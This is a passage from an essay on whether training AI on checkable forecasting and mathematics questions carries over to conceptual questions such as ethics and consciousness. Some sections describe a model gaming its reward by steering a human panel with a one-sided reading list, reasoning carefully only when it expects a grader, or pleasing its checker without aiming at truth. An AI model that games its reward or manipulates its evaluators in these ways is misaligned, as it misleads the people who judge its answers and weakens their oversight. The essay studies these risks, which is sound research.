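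People already extend rules in this way. Bentham's Bulldog points out that we believe stars still exist after they move too far away for us ever to see them again. No observation can confirm this, but the reasoning that works for visible stars supports it.

Shulman also argues that moral disputes often include claims whose flaws such rules could expose. People once said that women shouldn't be allowed into certain professions because women didn't want to enter them. If that had been true, a ban would have been unnecessary. Kings claimed a divine right to rule, and scholars they paid defended the claim. Checking for contradictions, factual errors and conflicts of interest would have helped in both cases.

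But this works best on the parts of a dispute that have checkable answers, and the plan gives no way to choose between two sets of rules that do equally well on them. Suppose one set gives more weight to intuitions about particular cases and the other to simple general principles. They might score the same in mathematics, physics and forecasting. But a model using the first set might reject the Repugnant Conclusion in population ethics because it seems terrible, while a model using the second might accept it because its premises are simple and appealing. The earlier scores would give no reason to prefer either answer.

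A difference in the scores could also mislead. A preference for simple theories may work in physics because the laws of physics are simple, and morality may not be simple. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the two kinds of question may call for different reasoning, but says that Shulman's plan comes about as close to the right answers as we can get. A reader of Forethought's newsletter, where the essay appeared, saw no reason to believe the second claim.

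Shulman hopes that agreement among AI systems would provide further evidence. Scientists of many religions agree about when the dinosaurs lived, and people from rival countries or parties might likewise train their own AI systems and find that they all give the same answers. The comparison is strongest for factual disputes. Scientists agree about dinosaurs because they can all examine the rocks, but agreement among AI systems about ethics might come from training on the same books.

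Shulman also suggests testing the rules on hard historical cases, for example by checking whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1900 could predict quantum mechanics. Such a test would be much closer to conceptual research than an ordinary forecasting question is. But Shulman acknowledges that major historical events are connected, so there may be too few independent cases to compare many sets of rules.

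### Predicting what people will conclude later

Another way to get a label is to turn a conceptual question into a forecast about people. Shulman briefly mentions training an AI to predict what "deeper dives" into a subject will find. A deeper dive into a disputed fact might turn up an original document, while one into a philosophical question would mostly consist of more reading, thinking and argument.

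Suppose a panel of 100 people will spend a month studying whether an AI system is conscious, then vote. Before they start, a model states the probability that most of them will vote yes. After the vote, a program computes the forecast's Brier score. The vote has a deadline and a clear outcome, and the panel never sees the model's forecast, so the model can't earn reward by persuading anyone.

Training a model to predict the panel's eventual judgment has an advantage over asking the panel to grade the model's answer immediately. An explanation that is satisfying for five minutes may look much worse after a month of objections, and a model that expected the panel to still accept it would lose reward. Predictions also cost much less than the panel's full process, so developers could use them in its place on many more questions.

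However, a proper scoring rule makes the model state the chance of a yes vote, which can be very different from the chance that yes is correct. Let *t* be the chance that the system is conscious, and *r* the chance that the panel reaches the right answer, whichever that is. The best forecast is

p = t × r + (1 − t) × (1 − r)

Suppose the probability that a claim is true, *t*, is 80%. If the panel's accuracy, *r*, is 90%, the best forecast of the probability that it will call the claim true is 74%. The forecast falls to 50% if *r* is 50%, and to 38% if *r* is 30%. Someone who knew *r* could work backward from the forecast to *t*, except when *r* is exactly 50%. Researchers could measure *r* on checkable questions by comparing the panel's votes with the truth, but they can't do this on conceptual questions.

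The choice of date also affects the label. In 1850, a model rewarded for predicting what physicists would believe in 1880 would have learned to answer that the aether exists. With a target date of 1920, it would have learned to answer that the aether doesn't exist. The later date gave a better label because of the experiments and theory done in between, so without new evidence, a later opinion may be no better than an earlier one.

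Philosophical opinion can change for reasons unrelated to the arguments. Logical positivists held, roughly, that a statement about the world is meaningless unless observation can test it. Bentham's Bulldog now counts this among the views that philosophers know to be false. The change may be real progress, but a model could have predicted part of it by noticing which professors had the most students, or which topics seemed old-fashioned to the young. Training on forecasts would reward that model as much as one that reached the same forecast by evaluating the arguments.

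Accurate forecasts of the panel's judgment raise a further puzzle. Suppose the panel members now give a 40% chance that the system is conscious, and the model, whose forecasts are reliable, predicts that they will give 70% in a month. If they expect good arguments to cause the change, they should raise their estimate now. This is the expected-evidence check from the work on consistency, applied to one person at two times. But if they expect tiredness or pressure from other members to cause it, they should ignore the forecast. They can't tell from the forecast alone which cause to expect.

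### When the model can influence the opinion

The problem is worse if the model also helps the panel think. Suppose the panel has a 60% chance of voting yes without the model's help. If the model can raise that chance to 95% by choosing a one-sided reading list, the expected Brier score of an accurate forecast improves from 0.24 to about 0.05. Training would then reward the model for making the panel predictable, much as it could reward a forecaster for causing a bank run.

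The reading list could mislead the panel without containing anything false. Shulman describes how newspapers can make readers hate a group by reporting only true stories about its members' misdeeds. Dai worries that an AI could convince a person of any of several answers to the same philosophical question while saying only things it believes. If so, the panel's vote would depend on which answer the AI chose to argue for.

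Developers might instead reward advice according to what people think of it after following it. This works well when the results are easy to see. Someone who follows advice on fixing a roof will learn whether it worked when it rains. But advice about how to live can change the person who later judges it. Suppose one piece of advice improves people's lives, and 70% of them approve of it a year later. Another leads people to join a close-knit sect that discourages doubt, and 95% approve. Training on later approval would favor the second piece of advice, even if everyone reported their opinion honestly.

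As a precaution, developers could keep the forecasting model away from the panel, as Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed for other forecasts. They could also divide the panel at random and give each half a reading list prepared by a different side. If both halves reached the same conclusion, the reading list would be less likely to have determined it. The label would be useless for training if the halves disagreed.

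Shulman suggests another check for misleading articles, which would also work on a reading list. Researchers could ask readers about related matters with known answers, such as government figures for wheat production in Iowa, and check whether the articles had made their beliefs more or less accurate. They could ask the panel on consciousness how the AI system works and what it has done in tests. A reading list that left panelists wrong about these facts would be suspect, though a list could still mislead them about whether the system is conscious without leaving them wrong about any checkable fact.

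## Whether training on checkable questions carries over

Developers could avoid many of these problems if training a model on checkable questions also improved its reasoning on questions nobody can check. Training on one kind of question sometimes improves answers to another, an effect called transfer. The evidence for transfer is fairly good between closely related tasks but thin between distant ones.

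### What the reward might strengthen

GRPO reinforces the reasoning in a good forecast along with the final probability. For example, a model forecasting whether a parliament will pass a bill by June might do best when it first estimates how often similar bills pass, then looks for reasons this one could be different. If training strengthens that habit, the model may also become better at judging a medical study or a philosophical argument, since both require weighing evidence on both sides.

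The reward could also strengthen a much narrower skill than weighing evidence. Suppose 20% of the training questions resolve yes, and the model starts by forecasting 40% for all of them. If it lowers every forecast to 20%, its expected Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16, although it hasn't weighed any evidence. It has learned how often such questions resolve no, which doesn't help it decide whether an AI system is conscious.

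A model might learn to reason carefully but do so only when it expects a score. Forecasting questions are easy to recognize by their deadlines and resolution rules, which most questions about ethics lack. Højmark and colleagues found that o3's behavior depended heavily on what it had learned about its grader, so a model could plausibly behave differently when it expects no grader.

A model would do better on new forecasting questions in all three cases, so researchers have to test it on something other than forecasting to tell the cases apart.

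### From one kind of forecast to another

Transfer can fail even within forecasting. When Levy's models trained on the prices of heavily traded bets, their training failed to carry over to questions that few people had discussed. Later versions trained on a wide variety of questions, including personal ones such as "If I do X, will I regret it?", and seemed to transfer best to a new tournament.

Chandak and colleagues found that the form of the answer matters too. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Manifold, another on 20,000 short-answer questions written from *Forbes* articles, and a third on 10,000 of each. They tested all three on new short-answer questions, using their version of the Brier score, in which higher is better. Before this training, the model scored −0.009. Short-answer training raised the score to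 0.086 and the mixture to 0.065, but yes-or-no training raised it only to 0.004. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, yes-or-no training and the mixture both improved forecasts, but short-answer training alone did not.

If training had mainly taught the models to weigh evidence about the future, it should have helped with both formats. But the two sets of questions also came from different sources and periods, with the Manifold questions going back five years, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

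The same researchers tested whether the training carried over to distant events by giving their final model questions that resolve as late as 2028 and applying ten consistency checks that Paleka and colleagues had designed. Their detailed results show that training reduced contradictions by 15% on the betting measure, though the main text of the paper gives 44%. Contradictions between the chance of two events together and the chance of each one fell by 75%, but contradictions rose by 46% on the negation check, the simplest of the ten, where a general habit of coherent reasoning should have helped first.

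Models have also had trouble with conditional questions, though these differ little from ordinary forecasting questions. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, as if they had partly misunderstood what a condition was. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement, but still rate the systems below the best superforecasters on such questions.

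### Good forecasters who missed AI progress

The skill of people with excellent forecasting records also doesn't always carry over to other subjects. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

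| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

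Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were already higher than most people's.

The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027. The 5% forecast that Alexander cites for a solution in 2026 was made in the summer of that year. Quanta Magazine published *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) on September 8.

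The 5% forecast may not be as bad as it looks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains his answer to a similar question for the institute's expert panel. Under that question's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so, and Clay waits at least two years after publication. Mayland therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027 but 40% for 2030. If the 5% came from a question with the same rules, the correct resolution for 2026 would be no, and 5% would have been too high.

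The rules can't explain the other misses, such as the test scores. They also don't fully explain the panel's forecasts for 2030, a date that left time for the two-year wait. The median forecast was about 20% for both experts and superforecasters.

One cause could explain most of these misses, so they don't count as many independent failures. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Forecasters were right about some things, including that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

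In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people who predicted AI's technical progress well have a worse record on politics, geopolitics and culture. Nardo's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. It correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, and then AI agents, but most of its political and cultural predictions were wrong.

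Many of the people who predicted the technology correctly extended steady trends on a graph, even when the result sounded like science fiction. Nardo points out that this method often can't be used for political change, or gives the wrong answer. Superforecasters have the reverse problem if they rely on the rule that things change more slowly than people expect. Both groups may be good at weighing evidence in general, but much of their success comes from knowing which rule of thumb suits the subject.

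AI forecasters seem to share the weakness. Alexander counts them among those who missed the pace of AI. Wilson found that they did about as well as people on ordinary questions, but evidently both could still make the same mistake about one subject.

### From forecasts to facts

The clearest transfer beyond forecasting is in calibration. Chandak and colleagues tested their trained model, without articles to consult, on SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (a broad exam). Its stated probabilities matched its accuracy better than before training on all three.

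When the model assigns an answer less than a 10% chance of being right, developers can replace it with "I do not know". Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 obscure questions right and 80 wrong. If training leads it to assign less than 10% to 60 of the wrong answers, this rule cuts the number of false statements from 80 to 20. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers reported that forecasting training reduced invented answers on SimpleQA.

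The model in this example still knows only 20 of the answers. It has become better at noticing when it is guessing, a skill that a general habit of weighing evidence would include. But it could also have simply learned to state lower probabilities. Most language models are overconfident on hard questions, so a model that became less confident about everything would look better calibrated on those too. To rule this out, researchers would need to check that it had also become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

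Calibration also carries over more easily than judgment. A model can often detect that it is unsure about a fact because its guesses differ each time. On a philosophical question, it may give the same wrong answer every time because that answer appears in many of the books it was trained on.

### From forecasts to open-ended judgment

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program for AI safety research, tested whether training carries over to less checkable work. It treats a model as truth-seeking if reasoning can lead the model to reject beliefs it absorbed in training. A model trained mostly on church texts in 1543, for example, would need this ability to take Copernicus seriously. Since nobody can measure the ability directly, the researchers identified seven ways a model can lack it and tried to measure those.

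| Failure | Measure |
|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail | Score from a language-model judge that uses a debate |
| Avoiding true answers that might offend | The same kind of judge |
| Repeating common wisdom | The same kind of judge |
| Confirmation bias | Whether the model's first belief predicts how it will change its mind |
| Sycophancy while reasoning | Whether the model does worse after a user backs a wrong answer |
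| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model can predict an answer from the model's other answers |
| Claims too vague to test | Whether an answer helps another model predict outside information |

The test for confirmation bias doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It applies a form of the expected-evidence check to one model's beliefs before and after it reasons. Something is wrong if those beliefs tend to rise when they start above 50% and fall when they start below it. For example, beliefs that start at 70% might end at 80% on average, and those that start at 30% might end at 20%. The researchers report that models with more of this bias also do worse at forecasting and at reviewing academic papers. But a model can also score as biased because its first estimates are too cautious. If 80% of the claims it first rates at 70% are true, good evidence should raise its beliefs in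 those claims on average.

The other measures have problems too. The judge's scores correlated at 0.595 with human ratings, which is respectable for such hard questions, but the researchers don't know whether the correlation would hold if someone trained a model against the judge. They checked the consistency measure against LMArena, a public ranking based on which answers users prefer, so this measure depends partly on human approval. The measure of vague claims had no correlation with that ranking, and the researchers count this measure as a failure.

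The researchers then trained models on one measure and tested them on others. About half the time, training did nothing useful or made the other measure worse. They found significant transfer for only two pairs:

- On conceptual questions, training for consistency reduced conceptual confusion.
- On forecasting questions, training for accuracy made forecasts more consistent.

In both cases the model stayed within one subject, and only the measure changed.

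The researchers also trained a model directly on forecasting, with the Brier score as its reward. Its forecasts became better calibrated and better at separating likely events from unlikely ones. (They report elsewhere that no training setup improved forecasting accuracy, which is consistent with this result only if they mean training on other signals.) Outside forecasting, the model became less likely to avoid true answers that might offend, which makes sense because the Brier score doesn't reward tact. This change is the study's best evidence that training on outcomes affects open-ended answers, but it was measured by a model judge, which could mistake a blunter style for greater honesty.

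Training with a different reward carried over much further. The researchers took human discussions of open-ended questions, including some from a web forum where people invite others to change their minds, and listed the considerations raised in each. The model's reward was the share of those considerations that it mentioned. Adding others or reaching a different conclusion did not lower the reward. Afterward, the model did much better on new subjects and on other measures. It also began to write its answers as forecasting reports with probabilities, without having been trained to do so.

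This signal is not ground truth, since people decided which considerations existed. It also rewards a model for mentioning as much as possible. The model improved because it became able to reason at much greater length, and the researchers thought it had become better at brainstorming but not obviously better at judgment. This matters in philosophy, where the hard part is often deciding how much weight each consideration deserves.

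Forecasting should teach that, so the researchers trained a model to find more considerations and then trained it on Brier scores. They were surprised that the combination worked poorly. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that both kinds of training teach a single habit of weighing evidence, though a technical problem with training in two stages might also explain it.

They also looked for a general habit by giving about ten models different written instructions on how to reason. If some instructions encouraged better reasoning of every kind, the ones that improved forecasts should also have improved reviews of academic papers. The correlation between forecast quality and review quality was zero. However, average Brier scores ranged only from about 0.215 to 0.235 across the instructions, so there was little difference in forecasting skill that could have shown up in the reviews.

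The researchers describe their work as preparation for later studies and ask readers not to treat it as conclusive. Their pessimism about transfer also fits poorly with the large gains from rewarding considerations. But a strong and general improvement in judgment from training on outcomes should show up in more than one measure.

### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models trained for reasoning. For most of the models that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other tasks, which included science questions, programming and planning.

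The developers of these models had used different data and methods, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They trained versions of one model with 14 billion parameters on mathematics alone. The versions trained by reinforcement learning generalized well to other subjects, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their general abilities. Imitation also changed the models' internal workings and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. This fits how the methods work, since reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives, while imitation can force it to produce text unlike its own.

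That is more encouraging than the forecasting results, and it suggests that some failures of transfer come from the training method. But science questions and programming tasks also have checkable answers, so good results on them show only that training on one checkable subject can help with another.

Another difficulty for philosophy is that training on formal proofs never rewards a model for doubting a premise. Spotting invalid steps is the skill most likely to carry over, but there is little reason to expect it to help a model assess a disputed premise, such as Gödel's claim that necessary existence is "positive".

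### Starting with easy tasks

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 for training AI systems on easy tasks that people can check, in the hope that the systems will bring the same approach to harder work that people can't check.

Human education gives the idea some support. A physics student spends years on problems with known answers, then researches questions nobody has answered. Teachers can train the student without having solved the research problem themselves. Rewards are also more reliable on easy tasks, since a judge is harder to fool on problems it can solve, as in Zhou's experiments.

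One objection is that easy tasks can't show what the model has learned to aim for. Suppose one model tries to give true answers and another tries to give answers that its checker will accept. If the checker is right about every easy task, the two models behave identically on those tasks and earn the same rewards. They behave differently only on hard tasks, where the checker makes mistakes, so adding more easy tasks wouldn't help.

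Hard questions may also need abilities that easy ones never exercise. An easy problem usually comes with everything needed to solve it. Much of the work in conceptual research is noticing that the question itself is confused, and a model could get every easy task right without ever having done this. The physics student also doesn't rely on the early problems alone, because experiments and colleagues keep correcting the student's mistakes for decades, while philosophy offers fewer such corrections.

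Neither objection shows that the approach would fail. Aiming for the truth might be simpler for a model to learn than tracking what a particular checker accepts, especially if it trains on many subjects with different checkers. An experiment could test this.

### A test with hidden answers

Researchers have no reliable way to score answers to conceptual questions, so they can't directly measure whether training improves those answers. They can, however, choose a subject whose answers they know and treat it as if they didn't know them.

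Researchers could test transfer using five subjects, such as forecasting, mathematics, medical diagnosis, the outcomes of court cases and whether published experiments replicate. They would train a model on four of them, never reward it for anything in the fifth, and then check its answers to questions from the fifth against a hidden key. Repeating this with each subject left out in turn would show whether transfer is general or occurs only between a few pairs of subjects.

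To make the result easier to interpret, the researchers should give a second model the same amount of training but reward it only for format, because training can improve answers even without rewarding correctness. They should also compare answers of similar length, since longer reasoning explained the largest gains in the truth-seeking study. And they should measure accuracy as well as calibration, because a model could appear to improve just by becoming less confident.

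The test questions should also look like conceptual ones. The researchers could ask for an essay on whether a treatment works, with no deadline, no request for a probability and no hint that anyone will grade it. If the model had to state its conclusion plainly, a program could compare that conclusion with the answer. A model that did well when a question looked like a test, but badly when the same question came up in conversation, would have learned to reason carefully only when grading seems likely.

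A harder version, like Shulman's proposed test on quantum mechanics, would use questions that were once conceptual but have since been settled, such as whether the Earth moves. Few such questions exist, but they come closest to the real problem because the people who first asked them could not check the answers.

Failure in these tests would be more informative than success. If training on four checkable subjects didn't improve a model's answers in a fifth, there would be little reason to expect it to help with consciousness or ethics. Success would show only that the training carries over to another subject where people have found the answers, and the questions that matter most here are ones people haven't been able to answer.
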